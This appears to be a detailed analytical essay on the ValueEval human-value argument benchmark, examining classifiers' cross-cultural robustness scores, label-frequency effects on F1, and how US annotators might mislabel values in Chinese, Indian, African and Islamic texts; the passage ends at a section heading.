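Kiesel and colleagues tested BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They trained it further on 4,240 of the American arguments, then applied it without retraining to 503 other American arguments and to all 250 arguments from elsewhere. They compared it with a baseline that assigns every value to every argument, and so finds all the right labels but also assigns many wrong ones.

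| F1-score | African | Chinese | Indian | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 54 values | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Baseline, 54 values | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| BERT, 20 categories | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Baseline, 20 categories | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.28 |

On individual values, BERT scored slightly lower on the African and Chinese parts than on the US part, and higher on the Indian part. On the 20 broader categories, it scored higher on all three non-US parts than on the US part, even though it was trained on US arguments. Kiesel and colleagues suggest that the Indian arguments may be easier because editors had made them clear. They see the results as first evidence that a cross-cultural taxonomy could lead to robust methods, but say this will take more data and research.

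The comparison is fragile, however. The 503 American test arguments address only seven conclusions, so another choice of topics could have given a noticeably different US score. The averages also cover different sets of values, with 53 in the US test arguments, 44 in the Indian, 39 in the Chinese and 33 in the African. Seven of the 33 African values occur in just one argument each. If BERT misses one of these values instead of recognising it, the African average can change by up to about 0.03, more than half the gap between the African and US scores. The results give no sign of a large drop in performance on non-US sources, but they can't rule out a moderate one.

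### The 2023 results

The main 2023 test set draws on the same three sources as the training data, so only the extra sets test classifiers on text from new sources.

Mirzakhmedova and colleagues report results for several classifiers on the 20 value categories. Besides BERT, they tested Meta's 2023 language model Llama-2-7B, both as released and after fine-tuning (further training) on the ValueEval training data. They also included the winning entry of the 2023 competition, an ensemble of 12 smaller language models.

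| F1-score, 20 categories | Main test set | Nahj al-Balagha | The New York Times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline that assigns every category | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Llama-2-7B as released | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| BERT | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Winning ensemble | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.25 |

All the classifiers score much lower on the Nahj al-Balagha than on the main test set, and even lower on The New York Times, a newspaper from the same country as the annotators and most of the training data. Cultural distance can't explain the drop on The New York Times, so it isn't safe to assume that the distance between Americans in the 2020s and a seventh-century religious leader explains the similar drop on the Islamic texts.

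The ranking of the two sets is less certain than the size of the drops, because the New York Times set has only 80 arguments. None is labelled with stimulation, tradition or "Power: resources", which leaves 17 categories in the average. Six of those occur in only one argument each, so recognising one more of them would raise average recall by about 0.06. A larger set of editorials might be as easy as the Nahj al-Balagha, or somewhat easier, but chance alone seems unlikely to explain a fall from 0.56 to 0.25.

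The extra validation set of Chinese arguments shows a much smaller difference. BERT scored 0.39 on them and 0.41 on the main validation set, and the fine-tuned Llama model scored 0.43 and 0.51, respectively. If cultural distance were the main influence, one would expect scores to drop more on translated answers from a Chinese website than on American editorials.

### How common labels are affects the score

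When Kiesel announced the Nahj al-Balagha test set, he mentioned that BERT, the baseline and random guessing all scored considerably lower on it. The baseline and random guessing don't use the text, so unfamiliar ideas or language cannot explain their lower scores, which resulted from the annotators assigning fewer labels.

Suppose a share r of arguments carries a certain label. The baseline assigns the label to all arguments, so its precision is r and its recall is 1. Its F1-score is therefore

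F1 = 2r / (1 + r)

On average, a category applies to about 15% of the arguments in the main test set, 7% of those from the Nahj al-Balagha and 8% of those from The New York Times. With these rates, the formula gives the baseline's scores of 0.26, 0.13 and 0.15. *MoVa* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a collection of resources for detecting morals and values in text, shows that a classifier which guesses a label at random, as often as the label really occurs, has an expected F1-score equal to that frequency, r.

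Subtracting the baseline is a simple way to correct for this:

| Lead over the baseline | Main test set | Nahj al-Balagha | The New York Times |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Winning ensemble | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

BERT's raw score fell by 0.14 on the Nahj al-Balagha, but its lead fell by only 0.01. Measured by its lead, BERT's apparent difficulty with the Islamic texts almost disappears, but its difficulty with the newspaper remains. The two stronger classifiers still lose some of their lead on both sets.

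The ensemble's F1-score fell from 0.56 on the main set to 0.34 on the Nahj al-Balagha, and its precision and recall help explain why. It found 62% of the right labels on both, but its precision fell from 0.51 to 0.23. Some of this would happen to any classifier, because labels are half as common in the Nahj al-Balagha. On the main set, the ensemble wrongly assigned a category to roughly 10.5% of the arguments that did not have it. If that rate and its recall had stayed the same, the rarer labels alone would have lowered its precision to about 0.31 and its F1-score to about 0.41. The lower frequency of labels therefore accounts for roughly two thirds of the drop in F1-score, and the remaining third reflects a higher rate of false alarms. This is only an approximation, because it treats 20 quite different categories as one.

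The averages also hide large differences between categories. Can (2023), in *Tübingen at SemEval-2023 Task 4*, lists separate scores for each one, including those of BERT and the baseline. Five of them show what can happen:

| Category | BERT, main | Baseline, main | BERT, Nahj al-Balagha | Baseline, Nahj al-Balagha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism: concern | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Face | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
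| Achievement | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Security: personal | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| Hedonism | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.03 |

"Universalism: concern", which covers equality, justice and peace, is the most common category in the main data but rare in the Nahj al-Balagha, where BERT's score falls steeply, as does the baseline's. Annotators assigned "Face", which covers reputation and social recognition, more often to the Islamic texts, and BERT's score for it more than doubles. In both cases, the change in BERT's score mostly follows the frequency of the label.

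"Achievement" and "Security: personal" are the two most common categories in the Nahj al-Balagha set, so their scores rest on dozens of arguments. On achievement, BERT loses its entire lead over the baseline. On personal security, it does worse than if it had assigned the label to every argument. These look like real failures to apply what BERT learned from the training data to the new texts.

Hedonism partly makes up for them. Only four of the 279 arguments are labelled with hedonism, and BERT could reach an F1-score of 0.67 by finding two of them without any false alarms. If we calculate BERT's lead for each of the 20 categories and then average the results, it falls from 0.14 on the main set to 0.09 on the Nahj al-Balagha, or to 0.07 without hedonism. This drop is not visible in the overall scores because the organisers averaged precision and recall over the categories before combining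 them into one F1-score. So the frequency of labels explains much of BERT's lower score, but how much depends on the method of averaging.

Scores on this set also need care because some have been reported wrongly or inconsistently. Kiesel (2023), in *ValueEval results published*, told participants that two results for the Nahj al-Balagha were wrong because of a software bug. Can gives the same system's score as 0.35 in the text and 0.30 in the results table. BERT's overall score is 0.28 both there and in the account by Mirzakhmedova and colleagues, so the bug probably did not affect it.

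The baseline also isn't a neutral measure of how difficult a set of texts is. Labels may be rarer in the Nahj al-Balagha because its arguments appeal to fewer values, as Mirzakhmedova and colleagues assume. But they may also be rarer because annotators in the US didn't recognise some of the values. In that case, subtracting the baseline would correct for a gap that the annotators had created.

### Why the effect of culture cannot be isolated

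It helps to write a classifier's score on a set of texts as a sum:

score = overall average + culture + source + pool + (culture × pool) + chance

"Culture" is the effect shared by all texts from a culture. "Source" is the additional effect of the website, book or newspaper a text comes from within that culture. "Pool" is the effect of who assigned the labels, and this effect is the same for all texts. "Culture × pool" is the interaction between the two, since a pool's labels may be easier or harder to predict for texts from some cultures than for others. For example, US annotators might label American texts consistently and Islamic texts erratically.

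The difference between the scores on two sets, such as the Nahj al-Balagha and The New York Times, is then

difference in score = difference in culture + difference in source + difference in interaction + chance

Using a single pool to label both sets cancels out the pool effect. The other terms remain, and the data provide only their total. Separating culture from source requires at least two sources from the same culture, and separating culture from the interaction requires at least two annotator pools.

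Suppose a classifier scores 0.10 lower on the Nahj al-Balagha even after a perfect correction for label frequency. Sermons and proverbs may be hard in general, in which case Puritan sermons from Massachusetts would produce the same drop. The classifier may instead have trouble with Islamic ideas, in which case editorials from a Tehran newspaper would produce it too. Or the classifier may handle both well, but the US annotators were so unsure about these texts that nobody could predict their labels. The score would be the same in all three cases, but each calls for a different remedy: more religious texts, more texts from Islamic cultures, or better annotation.

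If annotators misread foreign texts at random, their labels are hard to predict and the classifier appears less robust than it is. But if they misread them in a consistently American way, a classifier trained on American labels may repeat their mistakes and still score well, which hides the misreading.

Only the New York Times set gives some indication of how large the effect of a source can be within one culture. About 80% of the arguments in the main test set come from the IBM collection, written by American crowdworkers, so both sets are largely American. BERT still scored 0.18 lower on the New York Times set than on the main test set, or 0.07 lower after subtracting the baseline. Differences between sources can therefore be at least as large as the gap one might attribute to Islamic culture.

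The sets differ in genre, topic and how much translation and rewording each argument went through. The conclusions from The New York Times average 20 words, compared with fewer than six in the IBM collection. According to Webis, some of the Islamic arguments come from a second book, *Ghurar al-Hikam*. The data include the source book for each argument, so researchers could at least check whether classifiers do equally well on both books.

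The labelling rule also varied somewhat, because the expert reviewed the Nahj al-Balagha and New York Times arguments much more thoroughly than the rest. The classifiers therefore learned mainly from crowdworkers' judgments, but on these two sets they were tested against labels that an expert had partly corrected. Scores dropped on both sets, and this small concept shift could have lowered them even if the texts had matched the training texts in style and topic.

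A better test of the effect of culture would hold the genre constant, for instance by comparing editorials about the pandemic from several newspapers each in Lagos, Delhi and New York. The African editorials of 2022 would have been a useful start if they had stayed in the dataset. Separating the effect of a text's culture from its interaction with the annotators' background would also require a crossed design, in which every annotator group labels texts from every culture.

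### Which robustness claim survives

The results support a claim about particular sources and a particular group of annotators. After training on mostly American arguments, BERT, the fine-tuned Llama model and the winning ensemble all predict labels better than the baseline on English versions of arguments from Zhihu, the Nahj al-Balagha and The New York Times. A small pool of US crowdworkers assigned those labels, and an expert corrected some of them. On the Nahj al-Balagha and New York Times arguments, the stronger classifiers lose part of their advantage over the baseline, and BERT loses all of it on some common categories.

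This claim does not depend on whether the sources represent a culture, so Kiesel and colleagues are right that a benchmark can test robustness without representing one. That a classifier is robust across cultures is a stronger claim. It would require evidence that performance holds up on other sources from the same cultures, and that the labels are right by the standards of people who know the texts. Sampling more sources would help to meet the first requirement, but the second calls for different annotators.

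A better score on familiar sources does not establish greater robustness. BERT's score on the categories rose from 0.33 on the 2022 test set to 0.42 on the main 2023 test set, from which Mirzakhmedova and colleagues infer that the larger dataset helps to train more robust models. But each test set comes from the same sources as its training data. The larger dataset may well have made BERT more robust, but showing this would require testing the 2022 and 2023 versions of BERT on the same unfamiliar texts.

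### Newer language models

BERT and Llama 2 are long outdated, and more recent studies have tested language models that label arguments from written instructions, without training on ValueEval. "Unfamiliar source" means something different for these models, so their results do not simply extend the earlier ones. BERT learned the task from American arguments, so its score on Chinese arguments measures how well that learning carries over. A model that only receives instructions has no such training to carry over, and its developers may have trained it on text from Zhihu, on translations of the Nahj al-Balagha or even on the benchmark's own labels, which have been online for years.

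Senthilkumar, Homayounirad and Siebert (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Identify the Values Behind Arguments*, tested GPT-3.5-turbo, the model behind early versions of ChatGPT, on the 2022 data with three kinds of prompt. The first contained only instructions, the second added at least 20 labelled examples from the US training data, and the third also included model-written reasons for each label. On the 20 categories, GPT-3.5-turbo never did better than BERT in any region, though it matched BERT on the US part.

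Its results for individual values show how unstable scores on the smallest part are:

| F1-score, 54 values | African | Chinese | Indian | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, instructions only | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, with examples | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, with examples and reasons | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| BERT | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

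GPT-3.5-turbo only matches the baseline on the African arguments when it is given instructions alone, but it has the best African score of all when it is also given examples and reasons. The difference of 0.12 between the two prompts is larger than any difference between regions in BERT's results. Depending on the prompt, one could conclude that GPT-3.5-turbo is worst at African arguments or that it handles them better than American ones. Senthilkumar and colleagues warn that the non-US parts are too small for firm conclusions.

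Chen and colleagues obtained better results with newer models by asking about all 20 categories in a single prompt. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored 0.44 on the US part, compared with 0.34 for BERT. DeepSeek-V3, a model from a Chinese company, came second on the US part but first on the Chinese, Indian and African parts. Since US crowdworkers assigned all the labels, this means that DeepSeek-V3 was best at predicting how Americans read the texts in those three parts. It does not establish that a Chinese model understands non-Western arguments better, and a Chinese origin offers no obvious advantage on the Indian and African arguments.

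In one of their examples, an American argument for banning homeschooling says that the practice denies children critical life skills and contact with their peers. The annotators' labels include tradition, but GPT-4o-mini did not assign it. Chen and colleagues find the model's answer plausible, but it still counts as an error. If this can happen with an American argument and American annotators, a lower score on foreign texts need not mean that a model understood them less well. As models improve, more of their remaining errors could be plausible answers like this one.

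The highest score on the 2023 data, 0.69, comes from a system that combines two models. In *EAVIT* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025), a fine-tuned version of Llama 2 labels each argument five times. The system accepts categories that appear in more than 80% of the attempts, rejects those that appear in fewer than 20%, and passes the rest, about three per argument, to GPT-4o with their definitions. GPT-4o alone scored between 0.52 and 0.58, depending on the prompt, and the winning ensemble of 2023 scored 0.56.

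Zhu and colleagues' improvement is evidence of progress in predicting the crowdworkers' labels. They do not give separate scores for the Nahj al-Balagha or The New York Times, so their results don't show whether the system keeps its advantage on unfamiliar sources. Researchers have meanwhile turned to the successor dataset, where the task is to label single sentences. *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?* (2026), for example, studies that task and mentions the earlier arguments only as background. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 are well behind the best models of late 2026, so the published scores probably understate how well a current model could predict these labels.

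## How can readers from one culture mislabel the values implied in another's texts?

The robustness scores depend on labels that crowdworkers in the US assigned to texts from several cultures. Kiesel and colleagues acknowledge that annotators from one culture might misinterpret the values implied in a text from another, but don't explain how. Readers might assume the wrong unstated premise in an argument, or fail to recognise that an act expresses a value. The list of values may also lack a suitable label, and translation or rewriting may remove the clues that readers need.

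### The premise that readers supply themselves

An argument for a policy usually relies on three claims: the policy has some effect, the effect serves a value, and the value is worth pursuing. Writers often state only the first. In one argument from the Nahj al-Balagha, someone opposes giving to the poor in secret because open giving teaches others to give. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues list the argument's value categories as "Benevolence: caring" and "Universalism: concern". An American reader might complete the argument with the premise that more giving makes society fairer. A Muslim reader may know that the Qur'an compares open with secret almsgiving, and might add a premise about what God asks of believers. The labels match only the American reader's premise, though neither premise is in the text.

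Writers tend to leave out what they expect readers to know already. People who answer questions on Zhihu write for other Zhihu users, so the more widely those users share a premise, the less reason a writer has to state it. Outsiders are therefore least likely to find the most widely shared assumptions stated in the text.

When annotators infer different values from an argument, it can end up with no label. If three annotators each choose a different value, each value gets one yes and two noes, so a majority vote rejects all three. This could explain why one argument from the Nahj al-Balagha has no label. Its premise is that telling your hardships to people who can't help only humiliates you, so you should control yourself. The taxonomy includes "be self-disciplined" and "have social recognition", the second of which covers avoiding humiliation.

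### One value, different acts

In psychology, an instantiation of an abstract value is a concrete act, event or policy that people take to express that value. Recycling, for example, is an instantiation of protecting the environment. Paul Hanel and co-authors examined how instantiations differ between countries in *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (2018). They cite earlier research that found people in Turkey value equality as much as other Europeans but endorse gender equality less. In most of the European countries, people who cared more about equality also cared more about gender equality, but in Turkey the association was slightly negative.

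In the first of two studies, 630 people in João Pessoa (Brazil), Dharwad (India) and Cardiff (UK), mostly students, described typical situations in which a value matters. The study covered 23 of Schwartz's values, and each participant answered for four of them, so typically 30 to 40 people per country described each value.

Only two differences were very large. Among the Brazilians, 62% mentioned putting rubbish in a bin as a way of protecting the environment, compared with 3% of the Indians. Among the British participants, 57% associated creativity with art, compared with 6% of the Indians. Many smaller differences reflected local circumstances. Indians mentioned caste in connection with equality, and Brazilians mentioned electric fences in connection with family security. Brazilians also tended to understand social power as social responsibility, so someone labelling a Brazilian text could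 easily mistake a mention of social power for an appeal to dominance.

Hanel and colleagues suggest that participants may have left out some examples of a value because they took them for granted. Indian participants barely mentioned saving water as a way of protecting the environment, although it is part of daily life in their region. British participants didn't mention women or Black people in connection with equality, although earlier research had found both to be common examples in the UK.

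The second study tested whether people recognise which values examples from another country promote. Students from Brazil (427) and Britain (250) read short descriptions, such as "saving water", and chose which of six values each one promotes or answered "don't know". The researchers counted a description as correctly matched if participants chose the original value significantly more often than any other answer.

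| Examples typical of | Correct matches by Brazilians | Correct matches by British participants |
|---|---|---|
| The UK | 34 of 46 (74%) | 45 of 46 (98%) |
| Both countries | 13 of 18 (72%) | 16 of 18 (89%) |
| Brazil | 37 of 57 (65%) | 37 of 56 (66%) |
| Neither country | 10 of 17 (59%) | 12 of 17 (71%) |

Both groups recognised most of the foreign examples, which suggests outsiders can often label values correctly. But Brazilians failed on 12 of the 46 British examples, while British participants failed on one Brazilian example. Hanel and colleagues report that this difference is not statistically significant, but their test statistic (χ² = 1.53) matches a comparison of 34 successes with 45 that ignores the failures. If the failures are included, the probability of a gap this large arising by chance is well below 1%.

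The British participants may have answered more carefully, since they also did better on examples typical of both countries or neither. Their lead was 12 to 17 points on those examples, 24 points on British ones and one point on Brazilian ones. One would expect this pattern if each group also had a modest advantage on examples from its own country.

The two groups clearly disagreed on five examples. In one, 84% of the Brazilians matched "living your own life and not following the crowd" with self-discipline, while 83% of the British participants chose freedom. ValueEval's taxonomy places self-discipline under conformity and freedom of action under self-direction, which are on opposing sides of Schwartz's circle. A British annotator could therefore assign a Brazilian text a value that conflicts with the one its author meant.

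ValueEval's annotators could assign several values to an argument, so they didn't have to choose between freedom and self-discipline. But they had to interpret whole arguments instead of short phrases, and the arguments often came from places more distant from their own than Brazil is from the UK. The second study left out India, the only one of the three countries with its own part in ValueEval, because the researchers had struggled to understand many of the Indian answers in the first study. They mainly blame the participants' uneven English, but also consider that the Indians' reasoning may have been too unfamiliar for them to follow, even with help from Indian co-authors.

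### Concepts that the list lacks or files elsewhere

Cross-cultural psychologists distinguish emic concepts, which members of a culture use themselves, from etic concepts, which researchers use to compare cultures. ValueEval's 54 values are etic. A text may rely on an emic concept that matches none of them or overlaps with several.

Readers from another culture may mislabel arguments based on filial piety, the respect, obedience and care that children owe their parents in Confucian ethics. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a review of personality research, lists filial piety as a component of values alongside Schwartz's theory. In ValueEval, an argument that people should take in their ageing parents could count as "be honoring elders", "have the own family secured" or "be respecting traditions", which belong to three different categories. An annotator who chooses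 only family security is not exactly wrong, but the label then records a concern for the family's welfare when the writer may have meant a duty.

The taxonomy can also put a value under a heading that doesn't suit the text. Schwartz's *Basic Human Values* defines tradition as accepting the customs and ideas that one's culture or religion provides, so ValueEval puts religious faith in the category "Tradition". This makes sense for people who keep their parents' faith, but less sense for the first Muslims, who had broken with many of their ancestors' customs. The dataset adds categories automatically, so when an annotator correctly recognises faith in one of Ali's sermons, the dataset also labels the sermon an appeal to tradition.

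Schwartz reports that researchers in 18 countries added items to his questionnaire that they thought it might be missing. These items correlated as expected with the existing values to which he and his colleagues had assigned them, and no additional basic value emerged, so the theory is unlikely to miss a major human motivation. But two concepts can correlate without being interchangeable, so an annotator may still lack a label that fits.

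Kiesel and colleagues invited annotators to suggest missing values and received 48 suggestions, such as "be modern". Existing values could cover most of these. But all the annotators worked in the US and were unlikely to notice that a concept was missing if they didn't use it themselves.

### Clues that disappear in rewriting

People often infer a speaker's values from who is speaking, to whom and in what tone. The annotation template removed much of this information by introducing every speaker as "someone". Annotators were therefore asked to imagine an unnamed person saying what many Muslims revere as Ali's teaching. Translation can also remove irony, polite forms of address and allusions to scripture.

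Sometimes even the literal meaning is unclear. One premise from the Nahj al-Balagha is "Every mischief monger cannot even be reproved", which could mean that none of them can be reproved. The researchers' conclusion is that we should not reprove everyone who does something wrong, so the premise was probably a plea for leniency. The argument has no label, although the taxonomy includes "be forgiving".

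A conclusion also affects which value readers see in its premise. Another unlabelled argument has the premise that the human mind can understand anything and the conclusion that you can discover all the secrets of the world. Most readers would probably see an appeal to curiosity if the conclusion were that we should study nature, and an appeal to faith if it were that we should thank God for our minds.

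Rewriting can also help outsiders. A Farsi speaker who writes the conclusion for a puzzling proverb can spell out a point that Americans would have missed, but the label then depends partly on the speaker's interpretation. Kiesel and colleagues doubted that manually corrected machine translation, which they used for the Chinese part, would be enough for future datasets.

### Does a universal taxonomy prevent these errors?

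Kiesel and colleagues' main safeguard was to use a taxonomy that researchers had tested across cultures. The evidence for Schwartz's theory is strong. Schwartz reports finding its circular structure in samples from 67 nations, and *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012) cites supporting evidence from 82 countries. In *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, Schwartz and colleagues tested the newer version on 6,059 people in ten countries and could distinguish all 19 of its values.

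Larger studies followed. In *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, Schwartz and Cieciuch analysed answers from 53,472 people to 32 language versions of a questionnaire. The questionnaire measured 15 of the 19 values reliably in the vast majority of groups, and two more in most groups. In *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that the Chinese version consistently measured all 19 among 9,590 people.

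A questionnaire can be reliable in each country without its scores being comparable between countries. To test comparability, researchers model a person's answer x to a questionnaire item as

x = τ + λξ + ε

where ξ is how much the person cares about the value, λ is how strongly the item reflects it, τ is the expected answer when ξ is zero, and ε is random error. Configural invariance means that the same items reflect the same values in every country. Metric invariance also requires λ to be equal, and scalar invariance requires τ to be equal too. If people in one country rate an item highly out of politeness, for example, its τ is higher there, and comparing the countries' averages would be misleading.

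*Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* describes earlier studies of the 21-item version of the values questionnaire used in the European Social Survey. Researchers could distinguish only seven values instead of ten, and these met the standard for metric invariance but not scalar invariance. This may be partly because the questionnaire has only about two items per value.

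The main alternative to Schwartz's theory, Moral Foundations Theory, explains moral judgments through intuitions about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Scharfbillig, Reitis-Münstermann and colleagues (2026), in *ValuesML*, describe the successor to the ValueEval datasets of 2022 and 2023. They chose Schwartz's theory partly because the evidence that moral foundations apply across cultures is more mixed, and they cite, among other studies, a test of the foundations questionnaire in 27 countries. Kiesel and colleagues also mention an earlier attempt to label arguments with moral foundations, in which people often disagreed because the foundations were vague. Schwartz's theory therefore seems the better choice for a value-annotated benchmark.

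However, studies of Schwartz's theory mostly ask people about their own values, while annotators have to decide which values a text expresses. Let V be the list of values and f(t) the values from that list that a group of readers finds in a text t. The questionnaires provide evidence that V is suitable for both American and Chinese readers. They don't show that

f_US(t) = f_China(t)

for any particular text. The Brazilian and British students chose from the same six values and still mostly disagreed about what living your own life expresses. Scharfbillig and colleagues likewise treat values as universal but their expression as dependent on context.

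### Errors that all annotators share

Krippendorff's alpha compares annotators only with each other, so it can't detect an error that they all make. People from the same country may associate the same acts with the same values, and so misread a foreign text in the same way. High agreement is still good evidence against careless or random answers.

Suppose every annotator answers 80% of the questions correctly. If their errors are independent, the majority of three annotators is right with a probability of

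0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 ≈ 0.90

If 11 annotators are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority label is right about 99% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the majority is right only 80% of the time, however many annotators there are. Alpha, which measures agreement between annotators, would be 1 when the errors are shared and much lower when they are independent, even though independent errors lead to better final labels.

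MACE, the model that combined ValueEval's annotations, has the same weakness because it doesn't estimate an annotator's reliability separately for each source of texts. Suppose one of three annotators grew up in Chengdu and understands the Chinese arguments, while the other two misread them. MACE would estimate each annotator's reliability mainly from the far more numerous American arguments and give the annotator from Chengdu no extra weight on the Chinese ones.

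The later checks were not designed to find errors that annotators shared either. In 2022, the researchers reviewed the 48 arguments with more than ten values and removed some of the labels. They describe no similar check for arguments with too few labels, though readers who overlook values would be expected to assign too few. In 2023, according to the final paper, the expert reviewed arguments on which crowdworkers had disagreed, so a mistake they all made would not have prompted a review.

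Even expert annotators can share errors. For the successor dataset, Scharfbillig and colleagues automatically accepted a label if annotators had independently given it to the same passage, and they treated passages that nobody marked as expressing no value. But each of the nine languages had its own team of annotators, so the researchers could look for similar passages that the teams had labelled differently and ask the team leaders to discuss them. Comparing teams in this way can expose an error that everyone in one team shares, which is impossible with a single annotator pool.

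### Label frequencies that invite doubt

Some of the label frequencies that Mirzakhmedova and colleagues report look suspicious. Only 10% of the Nahj al-Balagha arguments carry the label "be holding religious faith", which seems low for a religious book, and none carries "be respecting traditions". Only 2.5% carry "be just", compared with 24% of the whole dataset, although the book includes a famous letter in which Ali tells a governor to rule justly. No argument in the Chinese part carries "be honoring elders", which is also surprising given the importance of filial piety in China.

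Readers who overlooked unfamiliar expressions of these values could produce such figures, but the figures could also arise without any mislabeling. "Be honoring elders" is rare everywhere, and applies to only 1.2% of the US arguments from 2022. At that rate, 100 independent arguments would include no example about 30% of the time. The Chinese part was estimated earlier to carry as much information as 41 independent arguments. Even if the true rate on Zhihu were 5%, 41 independent arguments would include no example about 12% of the time. Topics such as overtime and internet privacy also give people little reason to mention their elders.

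None of the 279 arguments from the Nahj al-Balagha carries the tradition label. At the rate of the whole dataset, about 21 would, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But advice on when to keep silent need not appeal to custom, and annotators who had recognised religious faith in an argument may have seen no reason to add tradition. The researchers may also have selected few passages about government, which would help explain why the justice label is so rare.

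The total number of labels is a further clue. Adding up the frequencies of all 54 values gives the average number of values per argument:

| Arguments | Values per argument |
|---|---|
| US, 2022 | 4.3 |
| African, 2022 | 2.8 |
| Chinese, 2022 | 2.7 |
| Indian, 2022 | 2.8 |
| Indian, added in 2023 | 4.6 |
| Nahj al-Balagha, 2023 | 1.5 |
| The New York Times, 2023 | 1.6 |

In 2022, the annotators found about a third fewer values in each of the three non-US parts than in the US part, which could mean that they overlooked some. But the 299 arguments added from the same Indian blog in 2023 average about 4.6 values each, assuming that the labels of the first 100 stayed the same. That is more than the American arguments averaged in 2022, even though workers in the US also annotated the new arguments. The new Indian premises are longer, at about 50 words instead of 30, which may have given annotators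 more to label. The New York Times arguments have almost as few values as those from the Nahj al-Balagha.

Length, genre and the round of annotation could therefore explain much of the variation, so these figures don't prove that any label is wrong. Labels could also be wrong where the frequencies are normal, because values that annotators miss in some arguments can be offset by values they wrongly see in others. Finding the errors would require people who know these cultures to label the same texts.

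## How much do labels change when annotators come from other cultures?

In published comparisons, two countries' majority labels differ on anywhere from about 6% to 71% of texts. Much of this spread comes from how researchers chose the texts and how many answer options they offered. People from the same country also disagree with each other, so these percentages don't show how much of the difference is due to culture. In most of these studies, annotators judged texts by their own standards, whereas ValueEval's annotators had to work out which values someone else's argument relies on.

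### Moral judgements in India and the US

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) found the smallest difference in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*. Their ETHICS benchmark includes short scenarios in which someone describes an action, labeled by whether the action was clearly wrong. To estimate the influence of culture, they had ten English-speaking crowdworkers from India relabel each short scenario in the test set. The Indian workers' majority label matched the US workers' label in 93.9% of cases. The researchers suspect that many of the remaining differences come from misunderstood idioms and similar confusion.

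The figure would probably have been lower if the researchers had not already removed ambiguous scenarios. They asked writers for one action that was clearly wrong and one that was not, and avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing. Five other workers then relabelled each scenario, and the researchers kept it only if at least four agreed. They cleaned the test set once more for consensus.

Suppose 90% of US workers consider an action wrong. The chance that at least four out of five workers agree with each other is about 92%, so the scenario will usually pass the filter. If only 60% consider it wrong, the chance falls to 42%. A share 15 points lower in India would turn the 60% majority into a 45% minority, but would still leave a large majority of 75% in the first case. The filter therefore removes many of the scenarios in which a modest cultural difference could change the label.

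The filter doesn't remove scenarios that nearly all Americans judge one way and nearly all Indians the other. The 93.9% figure is good evidence that such scenarios are rare among everyday situations. It is much weaker evidence about contested subjects, and the American arguments in ValueEval all concern controversial topics. The researchers also report no figure for a second group of ten Americans, who might also have differed from the original labels on a few percent of scenarios.

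### Hate speech in five countries

A study of hate speech includes a baseline of this kind. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023) presents CREHate, a dataset of 1,580 English posts labelled as hate or non-hate by 1,061 people in Australia, the UK, the US, Singapore and South Africa. Of these posts, 980 came from an existing, mostly North American dataset, and the researchers collected another 150 from each country except the US. Five people from each country labelled every post, and their majority vote became that country's label.

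Labels from all five countries matched on 56.2% of the posts, and labels from four of the five matched on another 25.5%. Labels from any two countries matched on 78.8% of the posts on average, ranging from 74.0% for Singapore and South Africa to 83.7% for Australia and the UK.

Lee and colleagues used a form of permutation test to find out whether nationality caused these differences. If nationality made no difference, the labels of five South Africans would be no more alike than those of any five people in the study. For each post, the researchers took all 25 labels, drew two groups of five at random regardless of country, and compared the two majority votes. They then calculated how often the random groups agreed across all posts. Over 100,000 repetitions, this figure averaged about 81%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. The average agreement between countries was 2.62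 standard deviations lower, which would be unlikely if nationality didn't matter.

The difference is only about 2.1 percentage points (2.62 × 0.8). Random groups disagreed on about 19% of posts and country groups on about 21%. If the random groups' split votes divided between 4–1 and 3–2 in the same proportions as the countries' votes, five random groups would all agree on only about 60% of posts, not much more than the 56.2% for the five countries.

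Some pairs of countries differed much more from the random groups. Singapore and South Africa agreed about 7 points less often than random groups did, while Australia and the UK agreed more often. Recruitment may explain part of this. The Australian, British and South African annotators came from Prolific, the American ones from Mechanical Turk and the Singaporean ones from a third platform, Tictag. The two pairs with the lowest agreement both include Singapore, so its labels may differ partly because a different kind of person works on Tictag.

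Average agreement between countries was also lower on the newer posts, collected from the other four countries, than on the older, mostly American ones (76.2% versus 80.5%). Many of the newer posts mention local groups or politics, such as the South African party EFF. But some came from comments on news videos, where people argue about divisive issues, so local references may not be the only reason for the lower agreement. Still, agreement on American texts could overstate agreement on texts from elsewhere.

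### Emotions, offensiveness and social norms

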